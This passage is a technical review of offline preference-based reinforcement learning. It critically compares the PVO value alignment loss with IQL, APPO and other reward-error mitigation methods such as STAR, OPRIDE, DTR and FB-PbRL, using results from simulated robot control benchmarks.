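Kang and Oh consider the squared Bellman error unsuited to preference data, and they state in the slides for their paper that standard TD learning yields no sample bound. This would be too strong as a claim about all step-level losses, since OPAC has such a bound. OPAC differs from standard TD learning by adding pessimism, correcting for double sampling and refitting the reward in every round. For ordinary TD learning with a fixed $\hat r$, the calculation above gives a bound only if training makes $b$ small. That isn't guaranteed without a further assumption such as Bellman completeness, and the earlier two-state example showed that TD learning can fail badly with an unfavourable combination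 of features and data.

The value alignment loss has one theoretical advantage, which arises when $\mathcal F$ contains the true values but not the optimal values for $\hat r$. Minimizing a step-level loss may then select worse values than the true ones, while PVO's bound of $4C_\mu e$ still holds. In the earlier example, two steps always occur together and have reward errors of 4 and −4. The true values therefore have step-level Bellman errors of −4 and 4, but zero value alignment loss.

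The advantage disappears once $\mathcal F$ contains both sets of values, as a large neural network might approximately do. The best available bound is then $2C_\mu e$ for either loss, so the theorems do not prove that a trajectory-level loss limits the damage from a wrong reward better or worse than accurate step-level learning does. Because this is only an upper bound, the actual damage could be greater with either method.

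## Direct comparisons on control tasks

We can't tell from the theorems which loss is less sensitive to errors in the learned reward, so we need experiments to compare them. Kang and Oh compared PVO with IQL and APPO on eleven simulated control tasks. PVO had the highest average on every group of datasets, but most of its lead over IQL came from a few tasks.

### Tasks, recordings and labels

Eight of the tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as closing boxes, turning dials and pressing buttons. Each is scored by the percentage of attempts that succeed. The other three come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), in which simulated bodies run or walk, and are scored by episode return.

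Each Meta-World task has two datasets. The medium-replay data contain the behaviour of agents that were learning the task online. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed the LiRE method, introduced these data so that results would reflect the quality of the estimated rewards. The DMControl data come from the same paper.

Kang and Oh generated the medium-expert data themselves. For most tasks they collected 600 trajectories:

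- 50 from an expert at the task
- 50 from experts at variants of the task with other goals
- 100 from experts at different tasks
- 200 from a random policy
- 200 from a policy that follows the expert half the time

Only one trajectory in twelve comes from an expert doing the task itself, and random noise was added to every action, so the label "medium-expert" overstates the quality of the data.

A script labelled the 500 or 1,000 pairs of segments by their true returns. *PrefO2O* (2026), which studies how to transfer preferences between tasks, describes such scripted labels as standard practice. The labels contain no mistakes and depend only on summed reward, which matches the reward model's assumption. The errors in $\hat r$ therefore came from sources such as the small number of labels and the difficulty of dividing a segment's return among its steps, not from careless annotators or people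 who judge segments on some other basis. When Kang and Oh call the reward misspecified, they mean that it is inaccurate, not that the preference model is wrong.

They ran PVO, IQL and APPO with five random seeds each. For the medium-replay data, they also copied published results for three other methods. Preference Transformer, whose reward model reads a sequence of steps, averaged 39.8 per cent success, and IPL averaged 26.9 per cent. Direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model, averaged 15.5 per cent. Beating DPPO is weak evidence of quality, because Taranovic and colleagues also found that DPPO performed poorly on their Meta-World data, with success rates from 1 to 35 per cent on ten tasks with 500 labels.

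### Results by task

In the tables below, a setting is one task with one number of labels.

| Data | PVO | IQL | APPO | Settings in which PVO beat IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World medium-replay (success, %) | 67.63 | 56.31 | 55.01 | 14 of 16 |
| Meta-World medium-expert (success, %) | 70.53 | 62.81 | 24.17 | 6 of 16, with 1 tie |
| DMControl (return) | 508.67 | 484.24 | 336.69 | 3 of 6 |

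On the medium-replay data, PVO beat IQL on every task except sweep. The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations over the five seeds.

| Medium-replay task | PVO, 500 labels | IQL, 500 | APPO, 500 | PVO, 1,000 labels | IQL, 1,000 | APPO, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 31.0 ± 22.4 | 27.8 ± 28.5 | 18.2 ± 15.6 | 58.7 ± 16.6 | 41.0 ± 22.0 | 34.2 ± 18.5 |
| dial-turn | 82.7 ± 6.5 | 74.6 ± 10.3 | 81.0 ± 4.5 | 84.3 ± 4.7 | 77.3 ± 10.6 | 81.4 ± 6.7 |
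| drawer-open | 99.5 ± 1.0 | 98.2 ± 3.5 | 87.7 ± 10.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.6 | 98.6 ± 2.7 |
| lever-pull | 93.9 ± 4.9 | 85.3 ± 3.2 | 75.8 ± 7.2 | 96.6 ± 2.8 | 87.0 ± 5.6 | 77.0 ± 4.4 |
| sweep-into | 37.9 ± 11.0 | 21.0 ± 7.9 | 24.1 ± 5.9 | 27.8 ± 4.4 | 24.0 ± 6.0 | 18.2 ± 11.1 |
| sweep | 87.7 ± 9.0 | 90.9 ± 6.3 | 26.8 ± 5.3 | 94.1 ± 6.3 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | 17.4 ± 12.4 |
| button-press-topdown | 56.8 ± 13.3 | 18.9 ± 12.1 | 53.5 ± 13.9 | 43.4 ± 19.0 | 20.0 ± 5.4 | 59.0 ± 19.0 |
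| button-press-topdown-wall | 39.4 ± 14.5 | 14.2 ± 5.3 | 64.3 ± 21.0 | 48.2 ± 14.5 | 22.5 ± 5.3 | 63.0 ± 18.4 |

PVO leads IQL by an average of 11.3 percentage points across the eight tasks. The two button-pressing tasks account for 62 per cent of the total lead, and without them the average falls to 5.8 points.

The medium-expert results are much less favourable to PVO:

| Medium-expert task | PVO, 500 labels | IQL, 500 | APPO, 500 | PVO, 1,000 labels | IQL, 1,000 | APPO, 1,000 |
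|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 49.4 ± 12.2 | 19.7 ± 12.0 | 1.9 ± 5.6 | 63.4 ± 23.7 | 57.3 ± 7.7 | 1.9 ± 1.1 |
| dial-turn | 73.4 ± 23.0 | 13.6 ± 9.0 | 42.6 ± 23.3 | 76.6 ± 12.7 | 26.7 ± 24.1 | 42.6 ± 12.8 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 88.5 ± 9.7 | 96.0 ± 8.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 80.2 ± 5.3 |
| lever-pull | 66.6 ± 18.1 | 71.3 ± 3.3 | 11.5 ± 9.9 | 69.3 ± 5.0 | 77.7 ± 7.0 | 10.0 ± 10.2 |
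| sweep-into | 85.1 ± 14.9 | 89.4 ± 6.0 | 49.6 ± 21.9 | 93.3 ± 8.3 | 95.0 ± 1.9 | 33.0 ± 9.7 |
| sweep | 96.8 ± 2.5 | 99.1 ± 0.8 | 3.5 ± 3.5 | 98.9 ± 1.4 | 99.3 ± 0.7 | 0.4 ± 0.8 |
| button-press-topdown | 70.4 ± 14.2 | 59.8 ± 18.1 | 3.2 ± 6.4 | 81.1 ± 5.0 | 78.2 ± 11.2 | 14.4 ± 7.9 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 2.7 ± 2.4 | 9.3 ± 3.0 | 3.4 ± 6.7 | 5.4 ± 7.8 | 8.5 ± 3.9 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |

Dial-turn alone accounts for 89 per cent of PVO's total lead here. Without dial-turn and box-close, IQL is ahead by an average of 1.8 points. Most of PVO's nine losses are small, and the largest is 8.4 points, on lever-pull.

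On DMControl, PVO's higher average comes entirely from cheetah-run:

| DMControl task | PVO, 500 labels | IQL, 500 | APPO, 500 | PVO, 1,000 labels | IQL, 1,000 | APPO, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah-run | 465 ± 52 | 300 ± 48 | 91 ± 39 | 500 ± 42 | 358 ± 17 | 225 ± 79 |
| walker-walk | 792 ± 85 | 927 ± 19 | 698 ± 81 | 895 ± 28 | 931 ± 17 | 823 ± 55 |
| quadruped-walk | 211 ± 42 | 213 ± 49 | 92 ± 53 | 188 ± 44 | 176 ± 79 | 92 ± 33 |

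Kang and Oh's results seem less favourable to PVO than they say. They describe PVO as better than IQL on quadruped-walk, where the differences are tiny compared with the variation between runs, and as comparable on walker-walk, where IQL's return is higher by 135 with 500 labels and by 37 with 1,000.

Kang and Oh write in their abstract that PVO "consistently outperforms strong baselines". This fairly describes the comparison with IQL on the medium-replay data, but over all 38 settings, PVO beat IQL in 23, lost in 14 and tied in one.

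### Other trajectory-level methods

A loss on whole segments is evidently not enough for good performance. APPO also uses a trajectory-level loss, yet it did far worse than IQL on the medium-expert data. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025), which introduced APPO, reported performance comparable with the best existing methods. The later comparison used the settings suggested in that paper, and APPO may need different ones for the new data. IPL, which also fits sums over segments, averaged less than half of IQL's success rate on the medium-replay data.

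However, the two methods that combine such a loss with a learned reward, PVO and APPO, both outperform IQL on some tasks. Both beat it by more than 20 points in all four button-pressing settings on the medium-replay data, and both also beat it on dial-turn with the medium-expert data. The shared loss is a plausible reason, since the two algorithms train their policies differently.

Kang and Oh also ran Flow to Better, which generates improved trajectories and trains a policy to imitate them. With 1,000 labels and three seeds on the medium-replay data, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time on drawer-open and 63 per cent on sweep-into, where PVO's success rate was 28 per cent. It scored zero on the other six tasks. Kang and Oh changed only the episode length from its default settings, so tuning might fix some of these failures.

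### Variation between runs

Many of the differences between PVO and IQL could be due to chance. On medium-replay box-close with 500 labels, for example, PVO leads by 3.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 18 points.

A rough test is whether a difference exceeds two standard errors. On the medium-replay data, seven of the 16 differences pass, all in favour of PVO. They are the four button-pressing settings, both lever-pull settings, and sweep-into with 500 labels. On the medium-expert data, PVO has three leads that pass, on both dial-turn settings and on box-close with 500 labels. IQL has one, on button-press-topdown-wall with 500 labels, and its lead on lever-pull with 1,000 labels is borderline. On DMControl, PVO's two leads on cheetah-run and IQL's two leads on walker-walk all pass.

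PVO is therefore probably better on several tasks and worse on at least one. The test doesn't account for the number of comparisons, though, and five seeds give only a crude estimate of the variation.

Kang and Oh also describe PVO as stable, mainly meaning that it performs reliably across datasets. They contrast it with IQL, which does well on medium-replay sweep but fails on button-press-topdown. Between runs on the same dataset, PVO varies slightly more than IQL. Its standard deviations average 9.4 points on the medium-replay data and 9.9 on the medium-expert data, compared with 8.4 and 6.8 for IQL. APPO's average on the medium-replay data is higher than PVO's, at 11.0.

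### From 500 to 1,000 labels

If PVO leads because reward errors affect it less, its lead should shrink as more labels make the reward model more accurate. On Meta-World, its average lead over IQL does shrink, from 12.3 to 10.4 points on the medium-replay data and from 10.3 to 5.2 on the medium-expert data.

These changes are too small to be informative, since each has a standard error of about 4 points if all the runs are treated as independent. The standard bound on the reward model's error implies that doubling the labels reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent. If PVO's lead were proportional to that error, it would fall from 12.3 to 8.7 points and from 10.3 to 7.3. The measured leads are compatible with this prediction, but also with no change.

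On the medium-replay data, the results for individual tasks fit the robustness explanation poorly. With more labels, PVO's lead over IQL on button-press-topdown falls from 38 to 23 points, but only because PVO drops from 57 to 43 per cent while IQL hardly changes. PVO also gets worse on sweep-into, from 38 to 28 per cent. On box-close, its lead grows from 3 to 18 points.

On DMControl, the average lead grows from 10 to 39 points of return, mostly because PVO improves on walker-walk. Where the lead shrinks, as on medium-expert box-close, another explanation is that a better reward model brings the rival method closer to the best score the data allow, which tends to shrink any method's lead.

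In a separate experiment on medium-replay dial-turn, Kang and Oh varied the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 and report that PVO lost little performance with as few as about 100. This is encouraging, since reward errors should be largest with the fewest labels, but the experiment covered only one task, and all three algorithms scored between 75 and 84 per cent on it with 500 or 1,000 labels. If 100 labels work nearly as well as 2,000, the task may not require an accurate reward.

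### Replacing only the loss

The most direct evidence for the value alignment loss comes from an ablation in which Kang and Oh replaced the TD loss in three offline algorithms with the value alignment loss and left the rest of each algorithm unchanged. The algorithms were IQL, which this change turns into PVO; extreme Q-learning (XQL), which estimates the value of the best action with a different regression method; and TD3+BC, an actor–critic algorithm whose policy is also trained to imitate the recorded actions.

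They ran all six versions on the eight medium-replay tasks with 1,000 labels. Each algorithm did better with the value alignment loss, and they describe the gains for XQL and TD3+BC as substantial. They summarised the results with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. With eight tasks and five seeds, this excludes the best ten and worst ten runs of each version. That limits the influence of extreme results, but it can also hide tasks on which an algorithm fails completely.

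The new loss improved three different algorithms, so its benefit is probably not specific to IQL. However, the ablation used only the medium-replay data, on which PVO beats IQL on nearly every task, and left out the medium-expert data, on which the TD loss did better in nine of 16 settings.

### Why the ablation doesn't identify the cause

Kang and Oh suggest that the value alignment loss performs better because it smooths reward errors over a trajectory. The ablation supports only the narrower conclusion that changing the loss improved the policies. The new loss changes several aspects of training at once, and some of these changes could help even if every reward were correct.

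One is how quickly reward information reaches earlier steps. Under the value alignment loss, a reward at the end of a 25-step segment affects the value of the first step in a single update instead of through a chain of updates. Another is the treatment of constant offsets, discussed earlier.

The new loss may also change how selective the policy is. PVO and IQL use the same advantage weighting, with $\beta=10$. If one loss produces larger advantages, the same $\beta$ makes its policy concentrate on fewer actions. Kang and Oh tried $\beta$ values of 3 and 10 for IQL, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

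The amount of data per update may also differ. The listed batch size is 256 for both algorithms, but it is not stated whether PVO's batch consists of single steps or pairs of segments. If it consists of pairs, each update of PVO's $Q$ network uses 12,800 steps, 50 times as many as IQL's.

Running both losses with the true reward would separate these explanations from robustness to reward error. If PVO's lead disappeared, reward errors would be the likely cause of IQL's failures, but if it remained, something else in the new loss would have to explain it. Kang and Oh don't report this comparison, so it isn't known whether IQL would still fail on medium-replay button-press-topdown without errors in $\hat r$.

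On other data, reward errors clearly do harm IQL. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports the following success rates on a separate medium-expert dataset, with a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons:

| Task | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| box-close | 65.0 ± 10.0 | 15.3 ± 7.0 |
| sweep | 85.3 ± 6.0 | 42.7 ± 9.2 |
| hammer | 65.0 ± 11.4 | 5.7 ± 7.0 |

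These figures can't serve as the missing control for PVO. On the medium-expert data that Kang and Oh generated, IQL reached 99 per cent on sweep with a learned reward, more than it reached with the true reward on the other dataset.

Kang and Oh also never varied the reward error directly. Changing the number of labels changes the error by an unknown amount at each step, and it doesn't separate wrong segment totals from correct totals that are wrongly divided among the steps. They also didn't compare the learned values with the returns that the policies actually earned. A policy can succeed often with inaccurate values if the best action still ranks first, so a high success rate can't show whether the value alignment loss reduced the value error.

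### Data quality and the transition model

Kang and Oh also tested how data quality affects the algorithms' performance. For dial-turn, they mixed trajectories from an expert policy, trained on multiple tasks and goals, with random trajectories, which made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data. Every algorithm did worse as the random share rose, but PVO outperformed IQL and APPO at every level.

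Dial-turn is a favourable choice for PVO because it is the task where PVO has its largest lead on the medium-expert data, which also mix expert and random behaviour. The same test on lever-pull or walker-walk would be more informative, because IQL did better there on at least some data. The experiment also varies coverage rather than reward error, though the two are connected because a random dataset contains few good segments for the reward model to learn from.

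The version of PVO with a learned transition model, described earlier, gives a further check. Its average success rate is higher than IQL's in all four combinations of dataset and number of labels:

| Data | Labels | PVO | PVO with transition model | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 500 | 66.20 | 64.08 | 53.86 |
| Medium-replay | 1,000 | 69.14 | 71.18 | 58.76 |
| Medium-expert | 500 | 68.06 | 68.46 | 57.78 |
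| Medium-expert | 1,000 | 73.00 | 71.16 | 67.84 |

The advantage therefore doesn't depend on using recorded next states. With this version, the lead over IQL on the medium-replay data grows from 10.2 to 12.4 points when the number of labels doubles, whereas with the usual version it shrinks. This is another reason to give the narrowing little weight.

### Independent tests and human labels

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of PVO and no later study that uses it as a baseline. The method is recent, so this is only weak evidence about its quality. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang and colleagues) cites APPO but not PVO, and compares its method with five other offline preference-based algorithms. *PrefMoE* (Yuan and colleagues) compares its method with two other reward models and an offline version of RIME.

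The value alignment loss also has no published test with human or deliberately corrupted labels, although suitable data exist. Yuan and colleagues use crowdsourced labels for simulated walking and maze tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses human labels for one dataset of a hopping robot and scripted labels for the rest.

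One human-labelled dataset covers button-press-topdown, a task on which PVO had a large lead over IQL with scripted labels. Yang and colleagues report success rates on this dataset of 71.2 per cent for their method and 70.0 per cent for LiRE. LiRE improves the reward model and then trains the policy with IQL, so a TD loss can evidently do well on this task. These scores aren't directly comparable with PVO's 57 and 43 per cent because the labels differ, but they suggest that better reward learning may remove much of the weakness PVO's loss is meant to address.

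Yang and colleagues also plotted learned rewards against true ones for two simulated walking-robot tasks. The learned rewards were compressed towards the middle of the range and matched the true ones poorly. When the researchers used them instead of the true rewards to specify the task for an already trained system, its returns were much lower. This comparison changes only the reward, a control missing from the PVO experiments.

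In another test, they flipped up to 20 per cent of the scripted labels on four tasks with a four-legged robot. Their method's performance declined gradually and stayed ahead of the baselines. The same test would be hard for PVO, because flipped labels can make the learned segment totals wrong, and the value alignment loss fits the values to those totals.

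## Other ways to limit the damage from a wrong reward

PVO changes how the value function uses a learned reward. Other methods change the reward model, the value update or the policy, and some remove a stage of the pipeline. Most protect against only one kind of error.

### Softer labels

When each pair of segments has a single answer, the likelihood loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between the segments grows. A reward model with few labels therefore becomes overconfident. In STAR, Bai and colleagues limit this by softening the labels, a step they call preference margin regularisation. A label of 1 becomes $1-\epsilon$ and a label of 0 becomes $\epsilon$. If $\tau^+$ is the preferred segment and $\tau^-$ the rejected one, the loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

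$$\hat r(\tau^+)-\hat r(\tau^-)=\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

The gap is 4.6 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 2.2 for $\epsilon=0.1$.

The disadvantage is that this target is the same whether the preferred segment is slightly or far better. Even with unlimited noisy answers for every pair, softening distorts the scale. At $\epsilon=0.1$, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78 and a gap of 5 shrinks to 2.1, so large gaps shrink more than small ones. Softening also acts only on segment totals, so it doesn't correct errors that cancel within a segment.

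Bai and colleagues plotted learned and true rewards over time for a running task and a window-opening task. The rewards learned from softened labels followed the true ones more closely. Softening with even $\epsilon=0.01$ improved the policies. The best $\epsilon$ was larger for tasks with fewer labels, as we would expect if softening prevents overfitting.

### Rewards from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data, and it does this best for data that resemble its training examples. In *DPR*, Pang and colleagues use this property to score single steps. They add noise to a state–action pair, have the model predict the noise, and turn the squared prediction error into a score between 0 and 1:

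$$D(s,a)=\exp\big(-\|\text{noise}-\text{predicted noise}\|^2\big).$$

Training raises $D$ for every step of a preferred segment and lowers it for every step of a rejected one. The reward is $-\log(1-D)$, averaged over several noise levels. The reward is 0.69 when $D$ is 0.5 and 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9.

This gives each step its own training target, but the target still comes from the whole segment's label, so a good step in a rejected segment counts as a bad example. In the earlier task with two starts, the recorded trajectory with action $a$ has the higher return in both cases. Training would therefore favour $a$ in both, which is wrong in case 2. More varied comparisons would reduce this problem, because good steps would also appear in preferred segments. The reward also has no upper limit. When $D$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the reward rises from 4.6 to 6.9, so overconfidence can still inflate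 it.

In a second version, the model predicts the noise twice, once under the condition "preferred" and once under "not preferred", and the score depends on how the two errors compare. If the errors are 0.2 and 0.7, respectively, the score is 0.62. Pang and colleagues introduced this version because a segment that wins one comparison may be worse than a segment that loses another.

The better policies they report, mentioned earlier, come from tests of both versions on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks with crowdsourced labels.

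### Conservative values in STAR

STAR's other component deals with overestimated values. Alongside the ordinary value function, it trains a conservative one, $Q_c$, whose targets use only actions in the stored data. The value of the next state is a soft maximum over those actions:

$$V_c(s')=\beta\log\mathbb E_{a'\sim\mathcal D}\big[\exp(Q_c(s',a')/\beta)\big].$$

Here $\beta$ is a temperature that plays the same role as the expectile in IQL. For two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, $V_c$ is 9.3 at $\beta=1$, 6.2 at $\beta=10$ and 5.1 at $\beta=100$. The conservative values define a reference policy that gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q_c)$. Training penalises the actual policy for moving away from this reference policy.

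Bai and colleagues prove that, when every state and action has its own value, $Q_c$ converges to at most the ordinary optimal value. But both functions learn from the same $\hat r$, so the bound applies to the value under the learned reward, not the true one. If $\hat r$ inflates the reward for a recorded step, $Q_c$ inherits the error. $Q_c$ still protects against bootstrapping error and against high values spreading from inflated steps to similar actions outside the data.

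Removing each component in turn gave the following results in online training, with episode returns for Cheetah Run and success rates in per cent for the other two tasks:

| Version | Cheetah Run | Window Open | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 713.5 | 65.0 | 81.2 |
| Without soft labels | 609.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| Without conservative values | 579.7 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0 | 41.6 |

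Conservative values contributed more than soft labels on all three tasks. They might help just as much with the true reward, so this result doesn't show that they reduced the effect of reward errors. STAR's penalty also prevents some improvement, because it discourages good actions that are missing from the data.

### Shorter horizons where values are uncertain

In *OPRIDE*, Yang and colleagues train several reward models and a value function for each. They use a smaller discount factor in the update where the value functions disagree most. The version that worked best used a discount factor of 0.7 for the 30 per cent of steps with the highest variance in each batch.

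A lower discount shrinks errors in later values. Suppose a step has a learned reward of 0.5 and the next state is worth 50. The target is 50 with a discount of 0.99 and 35.5 with a discount of 0.7. At 0.7, three steps reduce an error in the later value to about a third of its size. They shrink the rest of the value by the same factor, so a distant goal worth 10 would be worth only 3.4, and the agent might choose a smaller reward nearby.

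The smaller discount doesn't reduce the reward error at the uncertain step, because $\hat r$ enters the target in full. It also makes the estimate pessimistic only if the next value is positive. If the next state is worth −50, lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.7 raises its contribution from −49.5 to −35. *OPRIDE* avoids this problem by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. When all the reward models make the same mistake, their value functions may agree, so the discount stays high.

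*OPRIDE* also chooses which pairs people compare. It looks for two trajectories whose difference in value is most in dispute between two of the value functions. Yang and colleagues gave each method only 10 comparisons of 50-step segments per task, and trained the policies with IQL. An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks separates the two ideas. The average normalised returns were:

| Method | Choice of comparisons | Average score |
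|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | Its own baseline setting | 45.8 |
| Penalty on uncertain rewards | Random | 46.6 |
| Variance-based discount | Random | 58.1 |
| Variance-based discount | Disagreement between reward models | 56.8 |
| OPRIDE | Disagreement between value functions | 83.5 |

With random comparisons, lowering the discount worked better than penalising uncertain rewards. But choosing better comparisons added 25 points, about twice as much as lowering the discount added to Preference Transformer's score. The reward penalty looks much worse in a separate table in *OPRIDE*, but there it was used with random comparisons and measured against the full method.

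The scores also depend on the settings. On four of these tasks, raising the smaller discount from 0.7 to 0.95 lowered the average score from 84.7 to 71.0. On the bin-picking task, applying the smaller discount to 10 or 50 per cent of steps instead of 30 lowered the score from 93 to between 71 and 73. Finding the best settings requires trying policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

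*OPRIDE* also had the highest score on all five Atari games in a test with human labels, for which fifteen people each made 50 comparisons per game. That test doesn't separate the effect of the discount from that of the choice of comparisons. The paper's theorem doesn't cover the discount either, since it concerns a version of the algorithm that keeps $\gamma$ fixed.

### Policies tied to recorded returns

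DTR, the method of Tu and colleagues, acts on the policy. It builds on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes recent states, actions and the return still to come as input and learns to predict the recorded action. At test time, the model is given a high target return and imitates the behaviour that led to high returns in the data. It therefore tends to follow whole recordings, so it would avoid the false stitched path in their earlier example.

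Pure imitation also misses good stitched paths, so DTR adds a value function. The policy minimises

$$L_\pi=L_{\mathrm{DT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\Big],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{DT}}$ is the imitation loss and $\hat a_i$ is the action the policy proposes. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to imitate and then moves towards actions with higher estimated values.

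The value function uses multi-step targets. For a step at time $i$ in a recorded segment that ends at time $t$, the target is

$$\sum_{j=i}^{t-1}\gamma^{j-i}\hat r_j+\gamma^{t-i}Q(s_t,\hat a_t).$$

DTR uses the smaller of two estimates for the last term. Two reward errors of opposite sign nearly cancel if both are in this sum, but if one comes before step $i$, only the other affects the sum. The same holds for the returns that the sequence model takes as input, because they are sums of $\hat r$ over the rest of the trajectory. A trajectory with an inflated total will look like a good example to imitate.

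When DTR acts, it proposes actions for five target returns, from half to twice the highest in the dataset, and takes the one with the highest $Q$. This brings back some of the bias that comes from choosing a maximum. DTR lowers each target by a fixed amount per step instead of subtracting the learned reward, because Tu and colleagues don't trust the reward model on unfamiliar states.

The DTR experiments used nine datasets of simulated walking and running with crowdsourced labels. In the paper's own runs, DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 78.3 for an existing combination of a transformer and a value function and 67.5 for the Decision Transformer. DTR's score fell to 79.6 with a constant growth factor for $\lambda$ and to 80.3 without reward normalisation. IQL's score of 73.3 was copied from another paper.

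On six hand-manipulation datasets, DTR averaged 49.1 against 41.3 for the Decision Transformer, but plain imitation did better on both pen-turning datasets. The value function therefore helps on most tasks despite its errors. Tu and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss of return, but it applies to a pessimistic algorithm that searches over reward models, not to the method they tested.

Bai and colleagues compared STAR with DTR on a different set of human labels. The figures are averages of normalised scores, or of success rates for the robot arm:

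| Tasks | IQL, true reward | IQL, standard reward model | Preference Transformer | DTR | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 | 91.5 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 77.0 |

STAR scores about 3 points higher than DTR in each group. On the mazes, STAR's standard deviations are between 10 and 17 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The headline claim that STAR improves on earlier offline methods by 29.7 per cent is misleading as a comparison with DTR, because STAR's lead over DTR on the mazes and walking tasks combined is about 4 per cent. Inverse preference learning, which has no separate reward model, scored 79.3 on the robot arm, higher than both STAR and DTR.

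Scores from different papers aren't interchangeable, even on the same dataset. On one hopping-robot dataset, DTR scored 92.5 with the crowdsourced labels and 82.1 in Bai and colleagues' comparison.

### Training a value model directly

Some methods remove the reward model instead of correcting it. For language models, the usual pipeline trains a reward model on preferences, then trains a value model alongside the policy. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose training a value model directly on the preference data. This model predicts how good a partial answer is likely to be once complete. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), then freezes the value model and uses it to train the policy.

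They argue that the second stage adds no information, because nobody supplies new labels after the preferences are collected. Freezing the value model also stops its errors from changing during policy training. But two procedures can make different errors from the same information. The value model can be wrong for the same reasons as a reward model, including having too few labels and difficulty dividing credit within an answer.

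A frozen value model can also become outdated, because the value of a partial answer depends on which model completes it. If the original model would finish a proof correctly 30 per cent of the time and the trained model would do so 80 per cent of the time, a value of 0.3 is too low by the end of training. To avoid this, the method would have to account for the current policy.

DVPO matched or exceeded leading methods on three chat-quality benchmarks. These benchmarks score only the final answers, so they don't show whether DVPO's value estimates were more accurate. The result may also not carry over to robot control, where transitions can be random and a policy must often combine parts of different recordings.

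### Learning future visits before rewards

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, by a different group of Yang and colleagues, separates long-term prediction from the reward. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often it will visit them multiplied by the reward there:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}M^\pi(s,a,s',a')\,r(s',a').$$

The successor measure $M^\pi$ gives the expected number of future visits to each state under policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted. If that number is 6 for a state with a reward of 0.5, the state contributes 3 to the value. Because $M^\pi$ doesn't depend on the reward, an algorithm can learn it from unlabelled recordings.

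The method, FB-PbRL, approximates $M^\pi$ by the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$, where $F$ and $B$ are vectors of learned features. The vector $z$, typically a few hundred numbers, specifies the task. For a known reward, $z$ is the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the dataset, and the value is $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

The reward therefore enters through one average rather than a long chain of backups. A reward error $e$ changes $z$ by the average of $B(s,a)\,e(s,a)$. Independent errors largely cancel in this average, but an error shared by many similar states doesn't. Learning $M^\pi$ still involves bootstrapping, so the predicted visits can be wrong even if the reward is right.

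With preferences, FB-PbRL averages $B$ over each segment and searches for a $z$ that resembles the preferred segments more than the rejected ones, rather than computing $z$ from a reward. Yang and colleagues' derivation shows that, under standard conditions, this search amounts to fitting a reward of the form $B(s,a)^\top z$ with the Bradley–Terry model, although they describe the method as needing no reward model. The implied reward can still be wrong, but it comes from a much smaller class than a neural network's.

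In practice, FB-PbRL measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. This caps the predicted probability of any answer at 88 per cent, so the model can't keep growing more confident by scaling up $z$. STAR's soft labels have a similar effect.

The final stage adapts $F$ and $B$ to the task along with $z$. Yang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 scripted comparisons per task, on data from agents that had explored without a task. They also built a version with the same pretraining that fine-tunes with a standard reward model. Average returns over four tasks per robot were:

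| Robot | Best earlier preference method | Pretraining with a reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |

The version with a reward model already achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement for the first two robots and 38 per cent for the quadruped. Much of the gain thus comes from learning about the environment first, and the rest from searching for $z$ directly. The gain from the direct search is uncertain for the walker, because another table in the paper lists FB-PbRL at 795 instead of 763.

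Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the quadruped's returns by only about 10 per cent. But the method depends heavily on data coverage. In a task where a point moves to one of four corners, it scored 927 for one corner and 6 for another. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to sparse data for that corner. The method also requires a separate pretraining stage.

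### Good policies from uninformative rewards

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a method has handled reward errors well, because offline algorithms can succeed with a reward that contains no useful information. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reported this result. According to Yang and colleagues in *OPRIDE*, its experiments showed that offline training could still produce good policies when the reward was zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

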